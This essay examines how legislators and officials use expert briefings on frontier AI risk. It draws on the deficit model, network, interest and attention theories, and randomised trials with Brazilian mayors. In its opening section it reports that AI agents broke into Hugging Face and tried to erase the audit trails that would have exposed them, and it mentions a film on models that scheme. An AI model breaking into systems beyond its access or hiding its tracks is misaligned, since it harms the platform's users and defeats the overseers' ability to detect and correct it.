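# How legislators and civil servants use expert briefings on frontier AI risk

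## Who is briefed on frontier AI risk, and what counts as using a briefing

Researchers, campaigners, companies and government advisers brief legislators and officials on the risks of the most capable AI systems. On 16 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont brought Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, to a closed meeting at the US Capitol. Hinton warned members of Congress that they had perhaps a year to put safeguards in place. Only one Republican senator came, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, and a few hours later another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked a bill that would have made developers of advanced models build in an off switch.

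A briefing, broadly defined, is any expert information deliberately given to a policymaker, in person or in writing. Many people who organise briefings assume that legislators would act if they knew more, which science communication scholars call the deficit model. Testing this assumption requires specifying what the briefers claim, who hears them, and what would count as an effect.

### The risks that briefers describe

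Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as the technology advances. A general-purpose system can handle many kinds of task, such as writing code and answering medical questions. The second *International AI Safety Report* is probably the nearest thing to a standard text on frontier AI for policymakers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as damage to labour markets.

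The easiest risk to explain to a newcomer is misuse, in which a person uses AI to run a scam, break into a computer network or develop a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Briefers in late 2026 could cite a recent example from July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. The agents also tried to erase the audit trails that would have exposed them, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*. Hinton called the episode a "little Chernobyl". There has been no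 case in which people could not regain control at all.

Briefers sometimes conflate loss of control with extinction, which is a further claim. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit the AI company Anthropic, distinguished the two when he testified to New York City Council in October 2026. He said it is "more likely than not" that humanity loses control, and that this "could" end in extinction, as quoted in The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. The evidence is strongest for misuse, which has documented victims, and weaker for loss of control, where briefers can cite incidents. It is weakest for extinction, where the case rests on argument and expert judgement.

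This is why briefers rely so heavily on one sentence from 2023. On 30 May that year the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. Meta's leaders did not sign.

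The sentence contains no probability, date, explanation of how extinction would happen, or proposed law. These omissions probably helped people who disagree on all four to sign it. They also make the signatures weak evidence of how large the risk is, though a briefer can still cite them as good evidence that informed people take the possibility seriously.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes using the statement with UK parliamentarians on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI. She writes that a campaigner who asserts the risk in her own voice bears the burden of proof, so she gave parliamentarians the list of signatories to scan. When some objected that chief executives talk up the danger to attract investment, she answered that Hinton had left Google to speak out, and that some employees had been willing to forfeit millions of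 dollars in equity to do the same. This is a fair answer on motives, but a legislator who changes his mind on seeing the list is trusting the signatories and has not yet weighed an argument.

### Recipients and forms

Backbenchers, legislators who hold no government or leadership post, can ask questions, sign statements, sponsor bills and vote. Few know much about AI or have anyone to research it for them. García Martínez reports that UK members of parliament usually have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. A backbencher has little power to pass a law but can have considerable power to stop one. In the US Senate, a single objection defeats a request to pass a bill by unanimous consent, and Paul used this rule against the off-switch bill. He had not attended Sanders's briefing, since the only Republican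 senator there was John Kennedy of Louisiana.

Committee chairs choose the subjects of hearings and the witnesses. On 30 September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, held a hearing on rogue AI agents. The subcommittee heard from Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that studies AI companies' models (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). But chairs do not control which bills the full chamber votes on, and two weeks earlier Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

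Personal staff have no vote, but they often decide which requests reach the legislator and in what form. They act as evidence brokers, people who select research and pass it to policymakers. García Martínez found that staff were slightly more familiar with AI than the legislators they work for.

Ministers can commission work and give a bill the government's backing. They also have civil servants, some of whom are specialists. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, supplied part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. Civil servants draft policy, though they seldom announce it, and settle details such as what a company must report and to whom.

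The same information can reach any of these people in quite different ways:

- a private meeting, such as the 45 minutes that García Martínez asked of parliamentarians;
- a closed group briefing, such as the one-hour slot that Sanders arranged;
- a series of closed forums, such as the nine "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, organised from 2023;
- a public hearing, such as New York City Council's, where staff of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta testified as well as researchers who had left AI companies;
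- a demonstration or video, such as a two-minute film by the testing group Apollo Research about models that scheme, meaning that they pursue a goal covertly;
- an email, a letter or a written report.

These forms of briefing differ in how much becomes public. A hearing puts testimony on the public record. Sanders's briefing produced no transcript or sworn testimony, so outsiders know only what participants told reporters afterwards. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate never released a comprehensive record of Schumer's forums either. But García Martínez found that parliamentarians welcomed a private setting where they could ask "silly questions", which few politicians would risk in front of cameras. Legislators may therefore learn most in private settings, which are the hardest for outsiders to document.

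### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Carol Weiss spent years studying what the US government did with social research. Her 1979 paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* distinguished seven meanings of "using" research, according to AcaWiki's summary. Later scholars condensed these into three kinds of use.

Use is instrumental when evidence directly shapes a specific decision. This is what most people have in mind when they ask whether a briefing worked, but Weiss thought it uncommon. It requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear-cut, arrive while those people are deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss called this an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". She wrote that when research does shape decisions, they are usually narrow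 and low-level.

Frontier AI meets few of Weiss's conditions, since the findings are seldom clear-cut and large companies have a stake in the outcome. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders's letter of invitation to the September briefing cited Coxon's public resignation post and the recent hacking incident as reasons to meet. One of the speakers was Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated that incident. Expert information thus seems to have shaped when Sanders called the meeting and whom he asked to speak. This is a modest example of use because it affected an agenda and not the law, much as Weiss would have predicted. A statute with an incident-reporting clause taken from Painter's testimony would be a much stronger example.

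Conceptual use changes how a policymaker understands a problem, but no one can trace a decision to it. Weiss called this "enlightenment", by which she meant that ideas from research gradually influence how informed people think. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career connecting research with policy, cites an earlier article in which Weiss observed that officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to a problem.

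A possible AI example of conceptual use is a speech that Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, gave at the Munich Security Conference in 2025. García Martínez quotes him citing the first *International AI Safety Report* for the idea that danger might come "from the models themselves" and not only from malicious people who misuse them. That is a different kind of problem, and it points towards different remedies. But the speech shows only that Kyle repeated the idea, which he may have held before the report appeared. Conceptual use is also not always an improvement. Weiss warned that wrong generalisations spread the same way as sound ones, and that sensational work spreads most easily.

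Symbolic use means citing evidence to justify a position already held, or to delay a decision. On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that leading researchers feared human extinction within years, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. He had proposed a pause on AI development in August, so he was citing the warnings to support a position he already held. Such use can be sincere, and Weiss thought that research is more likely to affect the outcome when it finds partisans ready to fight for it.

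Legislators who want to delay regulation and those who want to pass it can both quote the "evidence dilemma" described by Bengio and colleagues. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### From exposure to law

Several steps separate a briefing from a law, and each has its own kind of evidence. The first is exposure, which means the information reached the legislator or an aide. The second is attention, which means someone read it or listened. The third is belief, which means it changed what that person thinks is true. The later steps are a public position (a speech or a signature), a bill, and a law.

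People drop out at every step. For illustration, if half of those briefed paid attention, half of those came to believe the message, and half of the believers spoke up, one briefed legislator in eight would take a public position. A real briefing could do better or worse, and people do not always move in this order. A politician may sign a statement because constituents demand it and form a belief later, if ever. Politeness also makes the early steps hard to judge. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians will not tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so she looks for actions such as an introduction to a colleague.

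Legislators can also accept that AI poses risks without acting on them. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that he supported guardrails for AI, but that the United States would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate (WYSO, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026). More briefing on loss of control would not have addressed that concern. Two weeks later he was promising "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

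The last two steps differ from the others because a law needs the agreement of a whole institution, while a person can form a belief or take a public position alone. For example, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had already introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", but it had been in committee since July, and its progress now depended on other people, whatever had persuaded the two sponsors.

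### Selection effects and random assignment

Even when a briefed legislator acts, the briefing may not be the reason. On 23 September 2026, one week after Hinton's visit, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). But *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) had noted the bill's announcement on 4 September, before the visit, and Sanders convened the briefing because he was already convinced.

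This problem is called a selection effect. People who accept a briefing already differ from those who decline it. Suppose 100 legislators are invited to a briefing and 35 of them already worry about AI. Twenty of the worried legislators attend, along with five others. Afterwards, all 35 worried legislators sign a statement and nobody else does, just as would have happened without the briefing. Although the briefing had no effect, 80% of those who attended signed (20 of 25), compared with 20% of those who stayed away (15 of 75), a gap of 60 percentage points.

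In symbols, let $Y_1$ be 1 if a legislator would sign after a briefing and 0 if not, and let $Y_0$ be the same for that legislator without one. With $E$ for the average over a group, the gap an observer sees is

$$E[Y_1 \mid \text{came}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{stayed away}] = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid \text{came}] + \big(E[Y_0 \mid \text{came}] - E[Y_0 \mid \text{stayed away}]\big).$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the briefing on those who attended, and the term in brackets is selection. In the imagined case, the effect is 0 points and selection is 60. Nobody can observe $Y_0$ for a legislator who attended, so counting signatures cannot separate the two.

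Randomly assigning invitations to a briefing removes selection bias. The invited and the uninvited are then alike on average, including in how worried they already were, so a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the invitation. Researchers have to compare everyone they invited with everyone they did not, because counting only those who attended would reintroduce selection bias.

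Trials of briefings have limits with politicians. Legislators talk to each other, so an uninvited member may hear the message from an invited one, which usually makes the effect look smaller than it is. Samples are also small. Suppose researchers briefed 50 US senators and not the other 50, and about 30% of each group would sign a statement anyway. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 18 percentage points between the groups, enough to hide any modest effect. Nor can a trial compare the laws passed by briefed and unbriefed members of Congress, because they all pass the same laws together. A trial can measure a briefing's effect on adopted policy only where many governments decide separately, as towns do.

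## The deficit model and the accounts that dispute it

If a trial finds that a briefing on AI risk changed nothing, the briefers may decide that they explained the risk badly and should try again. That makes sense if the deficit model is broadly right, but much less sense if legislators mostly listen to people they already trust, follow their party and district, or have no attention to spare. Scholars have argued for each of these alternatives, and the disagreement is partly about facts that researchers can check.

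### A name that critics gave

The deficit model began as an idea about the public. In 1983 the American researcher Jon Miller proposed a definition of scientific literacy that covered basic scientific words and facts, how science works, and policy issues that involve science. According to *The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016), most American adults were scientifically illiterate by that standard. Miller's work encouraged scientists to fill the gap in public knowledge, and many of them expected that people who knew more science would support it more.

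In Britain, the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, published the Bodmer report in 1985, which said that scientists had a duty to explain their work to the public. Three years later Brian Wynne, a critic of this approach, coined the term "deficit model" in a draft paper for a workshop at Lancaster. In *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, Nerlich (2017) traced the term to that paper, but had trouble finding the people who were supposed to have held the view. The Bodmer report did argue that wider understanding would improve public decisions, but only because people decide better when they understand the issues, "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made". Nerlich had not analysed the whole report, and a reader pointed her to a passage that links knowledge of science with support for basic research.

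The early evidence was also more mixed than the model's bad reputation suggests. From 1987 to 1990 a British research council funded eleven projects on public understanding of science. The physicist John Ziman, who presented the programme's results, concluded that a "simple deficit model" could not explain many of them, because people receive scientific knowledge from other people, who have interests of their own. But a 1989 *Nature* overview of the survey research tentatively reported that better-informed people tended to view science more favourably. Nerlich quotes one participant as saying that the book that became the programme's summary left out the three projects with numerical data.

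Policy scholars describe a close relative of the deficit model, the linear model, in which experts establish the facts and pass them to officials, who then act on them. Briefers on AI risk seldom say they believe in either model, which is unsurprising given that "deficit model" is a critic's label. But a campaign that spends most of its effort explaining the risk to legislators assumes that something like it is true. Research on the public cannot settle whether that assumption is sound. Legislators have staff, answer to voters and make decisions for a living, so they may respond to new information quite differently from a person who answers a survey about science.

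### The premises, and how each could fail

Applied to policymakers, the deficit model consists of three premises:

- **Ignorance:** policymakers lack the information.
- **Acceptance:** they would accept it if someone told them.
- **Action:** accepting it would change their decisions.

The premise that legislators neglect a risk out of ignorance is false if those who neglect it already know as much about it as those who act on it. A researcher could test this with a short quiz before any briefing, but it is hard to decide what the quiz should cover. A legislator may know that Hinton fears extinction but not know about the Hugging Face break-in or what an off-switch bill would require of a company.

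The acceptance premise fails if legislators understand a briefing and still do not believe it. Testing this requires measuring understanding and belief separately, because a legislator's misunderstanding shows only that the briefing was bad. The Bodmer report's more modest goal does not depend on this premise. A legislator who hears the case for loss of control, weighs it and concludes that the risk is small has become better informed, even though most AI campaigners would count the meeting as a failure.

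The action premise fails if beliefs change but decisions do not. Speaker Johnson supported guardrails but promised no legislation. He looks like a weak counterexample, because he may have accepted that AI needs guardrails without accepting that the risk is anywhere near as large as Hinton thinks.

Some arithmetic shows why it matters which premise is the weak one. Let $m$ be the share of legislators who lack the information, $a$ the share of those who accept it when told, and $d$ the share of those who then decide differently. The share whose decisions change is

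$$m \times a \times d.$$

Suppose that $m$ is 80%, $a$ is 50% and $d$ is 10%. Out of 100 legislators briefed, 40 come to accept the risk and four change a decision. A briefer who judges success by the number persuaded may try to make the presentation more persuasive, but convincing all 80 uninformed legislators would still change only eight decisions. If half of the original 40 acted on their new belief, 20 decisions would change without any improvement in the briefing.

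### Networks

In 1979 Nathan Caplan, an American social scientist, argued that researchers and policymakers form "two communities" with different values, rewards and languages. An AI researcher gets credit for being careful and original, while a legislator may need a position within days. As a result, he argued, useful research can fail to reach even a legislator who wants it. His account is still fairly close to the deficit model, because a good translator could fix the problem he describes.

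The political scientist Peter Haas moved further away from the deficit model. His *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* (Haas 1992) described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in their field. The members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Chemists who share only a profession would not qualify, and neither would a lobby whose members want the same law for different reasons. Haas also expected members, unlike an interest group, to withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes.

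In Haas's account, experts gain influence when leaders face a problem they do not understand, often after a crisis has disrupted their habits. The leaders turn to specialists, who explain the problem's causes and likely consequences and may change what the leaders think their own interests are. When governments considered banning chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, experts helped them see who would gain and who would lose. If members of the expert community then take posts in ministries and international bodies, their influence can outlast the crisis.

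Haas therefore agrees with the deficit model that policymakers lack information, but he disagrees about what follows. Leaders may not notice the gap, and when they do, they turn to experts with recognised standing. Haas notes that leaders also use expert advice for political reasons, to justify a policy they already want, to defend waiting, or to spread the blame if things go wrong. These uses are all symbolic, although he adds that experts consulted for such reasons sometimes push policy in directions the leaders had not planned.

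The people who warn about frontier AI probably do not form an epistemic community in this sense. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement share a worry, but not the causal beliefs or the policy goal that Haas requires. Smaller groups, such as the researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, probably come closer. If Haas is right, a legislator who hears from several groups with different causal beliefs has less reason to defer to any of them.

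The evidence for Haas's theory comes mostly from case studies. Contributors to his special issue compared policymakers' beliefs over time, and compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. These comparisons are better evidence than a single success story, but the countries also differed in other ways. Haas conceded that the international distribution of power strongly limits what experts can achieve. In one of the cases, on economic planning after the Second World War, experts could agree only on matters far from the political dispute. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research on the idea still looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases.

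A broader but shallower body of evidence comes from asking people what helps or hinders the use of research. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvær and colleagues, 2014) collected 145 studies, mainly about health policy. More than two-thirds reported that contact, collaboration and relationships mattered, and collaboration between researchers and policymakers was among the most frequently mentioned aids. Supporters of the network account like to cite this finding. But the most common barriers were poor access to good, relevant research and research that came too late, roughly as a believer in the deficit model would expect.

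These counts give only limited support to either side. Oliver and colleagues counted how often studies mentioned a factor, and an often-mentioned factor may still have little effect. Most of the studies reported perceptions or experiences. Only 14 offered documentary proof of how policymakers used evidence, and 11 reported direct observation. Studies that questioned both researchers and policymakers often included more researchers. An official who fears an audit also has a reason to say she could not find the research rather than admit she did not want it. The answers were similar in rich and poor countries, and Oliver and colleagues suspected that this reflected similar methods as much as similar politics.

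Legislators also rely on networks among themselves. A member with no time to study a bill may adopt the position of a colleague she trusts, which political scientists call cue-taking. A briefing could then matter a great deal to one respected member and hardly at all to the colleagues who follow her. On this account, a campaigner who briefs 70 legislators may achieve less than one who briefs the three whom the others trust.

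### Interests

A legislator may understand and trust a briefing and still have what she considers good reasons to do nothing. Party leaders can help or hurt her career. Her constituents may want the jobs that a new data centre would bring, or fear losing their own jobs to AI. Companies can offer campaign money now and perhaps employment later. These interests can favour regulation or oppose it. In either case, on a simple version of the interest account, the ignorance and acceptance premises may both be true, but the action premise fails because the briefing does not change the legislator's incentives.

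The best-developed theory of conflict between organised sides is the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith began publishing in the late 1980s. It concerns beliefs as well as interests. Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, assume that most policy is made in "subsystems" of legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who specialise in one issue. Members with similar beliefs form coalitions that coordinate against their opponents, usually for a decade or more. Researchers belong to these coalitions too, so a legislator may see a visiting expert as a member of one side.

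Sabatier and Weible divide beliefs into three levels:

- **Deep core beliefs** are general convictions, such as how far governments should interfere with markets. People acquire them mainly in childhood and rarely change them.
- **Policy core beliefs** apply those convictions to a whole policy area. In AI policy, one would be that the state should be able to stop a company from training a dangerous model.
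- **Secondary beliefs** concern details, such as how many days a company should have to report an incident.

Information is most likely to change secondary beliefs, because changing them takes less evidence and the agreement of fewer people. Even then, learning may take ten years or more. At the higher levels of belief, people judge evidence more favourably when it supports what they already believe or want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Opponents can therefore read the same report and both feel confirmed. Sabatier and Weible add the "devil shift", a tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more wicked than they are. A campaigner who thinks that AI companies own Congress and a lobbyist who thinks that campaigners want to end all AI research may both be examples.

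In such a conflict, a briefing mainly gives coalitions information they can use to persuade officials, answer opponents and keep their own members together. They sometimes distort that information. Major policy change requires something else, such as an election, a disaster or a negotiated settlement. A disaster can count even if people within the policy area helped to cause it, as with the oil spill off Santa Barbara. But a shock is not enough by itself, because somebody still has to turn the public attention into a law.

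Scholars disagree about whether beliefs or material interests have more influence on what political actors do. Sabatier and Weible cite a study of offshore oil leasing which found that self-interest mattered more for economic groups than for ideological ones. Another study found that political actors gave up some policy core beliefs for the sake of party unity and votes. But Weible's research on marine reserves in California found that shared beliefs predicted who worked with whom better than perceived power did. When a legislator tells a briefer that she is convinced and then votes the other way, she may have been telling the truth if material interests dominate, but she was probably never convinced if beliefs do.

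The framework may underestimate how much a briefing on frontier AI can achieve. It grew out of long fights over energy and the environment, and it distinguishes mature subsystems from new ones, where people have not specialised for long. AI policy is new, and the joint bill of the Republican Hawley and the Democrat Blumenthal suggests that the coalitions had not yet divided along party lines. A legislator who has not joined a coalition has fewer beliefs to defend, and an early briefing might influence which one she joins.

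Weible (2008), in *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems*, reviewed several theories of policymaking and concluded that instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use can all occur in the same dispute, and that which one dominates depends on the context. Opposing coalitions are more likely to learn from each other when conflict is moderate, when both sides have the technical resources to argue, and when they meet in a professional forum to discuss partly secondary questions. A closed seminar on how to test models for dangerous abilities fits this description fairly well, unlike a public hearing on whether AI will kill everyone.

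### Many sources and little attention

Paul Cairney, a political scientist, and Kathryn Oliver, who led the 2014 review, have argued that researchers misjudge how research fits into a policymaker's work. No one can consider all the evidence on every issue, so policymakers take shortcuts. Some are deliberate, such as relying on certain kinds of source, and others draw on emotion, habit and gut feeling. Researchers therefore have to compete for attention before they can persuade anyone.

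An expert's briefing competes with other kinds of evidence. In the 2014 review, 59 of the 145 studies looked at informal evidence, including local data, clinical expertise and personal experience. A legislator who meets a constituent whose employer replaced her with a chatbot has learned something about AI from this kind of evidence. If he then gives more time to jobs than to loss of control, he may be weighing two real problems, one of which he has seen. It would be a mistake to call this ignorance, or to assume that he ignored the briefing because of a donor.

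Two of the theories that Weible reviewed explain when attention shifts. In John Kingdon's multiple streams theory, an issue reaches the agenda when someone skilful joins three things that usually develop separately: a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment. Experts can help with the problem and the proposal but have much less control over the moment. In September 2026 Congress had a problem, the break-in at Hugging Face, and a proposal, the off-switch bill, but the politics were not favourable enough to stop a single senator from blocking the bill.

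Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue in their theory of punctuated equilibrium that policymakers neglect contrary information for years and then overreact to it. Nuclear power is their classic example. Scientists helped create the industry's good image after the Second World War, and policy changed only gradually for nearly 20 years. Scientists leaked concerns about safety in the 1960s, and major policy changes followed in the 1970s. If AI policy develops this way, a briefing that seems to have failed may have helped prepare a later change. But this makes the theory hard to test, since almost any failed briefing could turn out to matter ten years later.

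A surge of interest in AI after an accident would not help much in choosing between the rival accounts, because they all expect a crisis to have political effects. Haas expects leaders to consult experts, Sabatier and Weible expect power to shift between coalitions, and Kingdon expects entrepreneurs to take advantage of the crisis. Later events would be more informative. It would fit Haas's account if legislators turned to experts they already knew, Sabatier and Weible's if the side that already wanted regulation gained seats and votes, and Kingdon's if Congress passed whichever bill was ready.

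### In defence of telling people things

Information still matters. A legislator who has never heard of loss of control cannot ask a minister about it, however well connected she is and whatever her voters want. *In science communication, why does the idea of the public deficit always return?* (2016) argues more generally that the deficit model has a necessary but not sufficient role in science communication. Critics of the model tend to show that facts are not sufficient, but then give advice that treats them as unnecessary.

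Besley and Yeo argue in a July 2026 commentary, *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think It Is*, that the evidence against the deficit model shows only a weak relationship between textbook knowledge and favourable attitudes to science, not that every kind of information has little effect. They point to substantial evidence that communication, including well-designed one-way communication, can affect beliefs and feelings when it covers risks and benefits, social norms, people's ability to do something about a problem, or the trustworthiness of those involved. They write that such changes in beliefs and feelings often go together with behaviour, but do not claim that the changes cause it.

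This is a good argument against telling AI researchers to stop explaining things. A briefing on how neural networks work is textbook knowledge, and on this evidence it will probably do little. More promising kinds of information include what an AI agent did in July, what a bill would require and what a legislator can do this month.

But the reply also uses "information" too broadly. Suppose a campaigner tells a member of parliament that 50 colleagues have signed a statement, and she signs it too. In a sense he has filled a gap in her knowledge, but she may know no more about AI than before, and supporters of the network account would call this cue-taking. If the deficit model covers every case in which a person learns something and then acts, no experiment could refute it. It is more useful to limit the model to its original subject, information about the risk itself, and to count news about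 colleagues or voters separately.

The deficit model can also be defended by comparison with weather forecasts. Nerlich remarked, in a discussion under her essay, that people look at the forecast, fill a gap in their knowledge and take an umbrella. Hardly anyone objects to being informed in this way. One of her readers suggested that this works because people can quickly check whether the forecast was right, and she agreed. Briefings on AI risk vary in how easily their claims can be checked. A legislator can check within months whether models have become better at breaking into computers, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time to make use of the result. The deficit model should therefore work better for briefings on near-term misuse than for briefings on extinction, even when the same expert gives both.

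### Why scientists return to the model

Simis and colleagues ask why scientists keep relying on the deficit model after decades of criticism. They first suggest that training is to blame, because scientists learn to change their minds when the evidence changes and expect others to do the same. Science graduate programmes also don't usually teach communication or the research on how people form opinions.

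They tested a related idea by surveying scientists at a large American research university. Those with a higher opinion of the social sciences were less likely to hold the deficit model, at least about public attitudes to nanotechnology. But the association was slight. Attitudes to social science explained an extra 1.4% of the variation between respondents, and the result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. All the factors in their analysis together explained less than 7%, so most of the variation had other causes.

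Simis and colleagues also looked at what scientists wrote when asked what "the public" brought to mind. About three-quarters of the coded responses treated the public as people other than themselves, and 18% did so with some contempt. One respondent wrote that "most people are idiots". Simis and colleagues expect scientists with such views to hold on to the deficit model. They did not ask about legislators, though some AI researchers may feel this way about Congress.

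Their last explanation probably applies best to AI. In the deficit model, there is one cause, ignorance, and one remedy, education, which people in both parties can support. Briefings are attractive for the same reason. A senator who opposes every AI bill can still agree that his colleagues should understand the technology, an AI company can sponsor the seminar, and funders can count the meetings. No comparably simple programme exists for changing what a senator's voters want or whom she trusts, so organisations may keep giving briefings even when they suspect that ignorance is not the main problem.

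### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations about what a busy legislator with no settled view on AI will do after a visitor clearly explains a risk she had not heard of. They can also each be right about different people, or about different steps in the same person's response. For example, she might forget the briefing because of a budget crisis, remember it when a colleague mentions it, and then vote with her party. The table separates material interests from coalition beliefs because they imply different things about whether she will believe the visitor.

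| Account | Expected result of the explanation | What should increase the effect | Finding that would count against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit model | She accepts that the risk is real and changes a decision, such as a vote or a question to a minister | Clearer and more complete information about the risk | She understands and believes the visitor but decides as she would have done anyway |
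| Networks | She does little unless she trusts the visitor or someone who vouches for him | The same message from a colleague or an established adviser | A stranger moves her as much as a trusted colleague does |
| Material interests | She may believe the visitor, but acts only if her party, voters and supporters allow it | Pressure from voters, a change in the party's position, or an action that costs her little | Legislators act at the same rate whether acting helps or harms their careers |
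| Coalition beliefs | She interprets the risk through her existing views on government and markets, and may change her mind about details | A shock, or a forum where both sides discuss technical questions | Briefings change core positions as easily as details, among opponents of regulation as well as supporters |
| Multiple sources | She soon turns to other matters unless she has a relevant decision to make | Good timing, a short message and a proposal ready for use | The effect is the same in a quiet week and a crowded one, with or without a decision to make |

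## Trials that gave research findings to mayors, cities and legislators

The best experimental evidence for the deficit model comes from Brazil, where researchers told mayors about a cheap way to collect more tax and checked more than a year later whether their municipalities were using it. Studies of American cities and state legislatures are less encouraging for people who give briefings. None of this work concerned AI, but it measured what officials did, whereas most of the studies in the 2014 review of barriers relied on what people said about using research.

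### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association that trains mayors and represents their interests in the capital. Each of Brazil's 5,570 municipalities has an elected mayor with a lot of power over local policy, so the researchers could measure changes in policy as well as in opinion.

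The larger experiment took place at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor described letters that remind people to pay their taxes, showed a template, and presented the results of trials in which such letters had worked. She also listed the features that helped: a deadline, a warning about fines and audits, and a sentence saying that most people pay on time.

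Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached a mayor or tax official in 81% of them. In the control group, 32% of municipalities used some kind of tax reminder. Attending the session raised this share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 5.3. A range of about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, which should contain the true effect 95% of the time, runs from just below zero to about 21 points, so the session may have had a large effect or almost none.

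Because the mayors who came were younger and better educated than those who stayed away, Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and scaled up the difference:

$$\text{effect of attending} = \frac{\text{adoption if invited} - \text{adoption if not invited}}{\text{attendance if invited} - \text{attendance if not invited}}.$$

This works if an invitation affects policy only by getting mayors to attend. Since fewer than 1% of the control group attended, an effect of 10.3 points implies that about four more municipalities used reminders for every 100 invitations.

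Something other than the research findings could have caused the change. Mayors may have just learned that reminder letters exist, or started to think more about tax. The second possibility looks less likely because the session had no effect on another common tax policy, financial rewards for paying. The session also made beliefs about the letters more accurate, even among tax officials who had not attended. But Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked equally well. In that case the mayors might have been trusting their own association, as the network account would predict.

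The smaller experiment measured officials' beliefs. At 14 of the confederation's meetings in 2017 and 2018, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, used a tablet to estimate how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn the result of a real study. The average offer was 45 tickets, worth roughly $36. Officials offered 9% more for the results of large studies than for those of small ones.

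Most of them received the result whatever they had offered, so the researchers could also observe officials who were not keen to pay. On average, the result changed their beliefs as follows:

$$\text{new belief} = 0.68 \times \text{old belief} + 0.32 \times \text{study result}.$$

An extra year of Brazilian high school raises test scores by about 0.20 standard deviations. An official who expected a gain of 0.40 would, on average, lower her estimate to about 0.30 after seeing a study that found 0.10. But about 28% of officials did not change their estimate at all and 15% moved away from the study's result, though some of this may be due to rounding. On average, officials did not discount findings that contradicted their earlier views, but other belief experiments disagree on this point.

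The experiments support all three premises of the deficit model for these policies. Many mayors were not using reminder letters, those who heard about the letters came to hold more accurate beliefs, and some of them acted. But the effect was modest. About 68% of municipalities were not using the letters, so a rise of 10.3 points means that attending a session led roughly 15% of the mayors who were not already using them to start.

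Hjort and colleagues chose the letters partly because mayors had said they wanted more tax revenue. The letters were also inexpensive and not obviously controversial, so the result does not show that mayors ignore their own interests.

### Cities that already had the evidence

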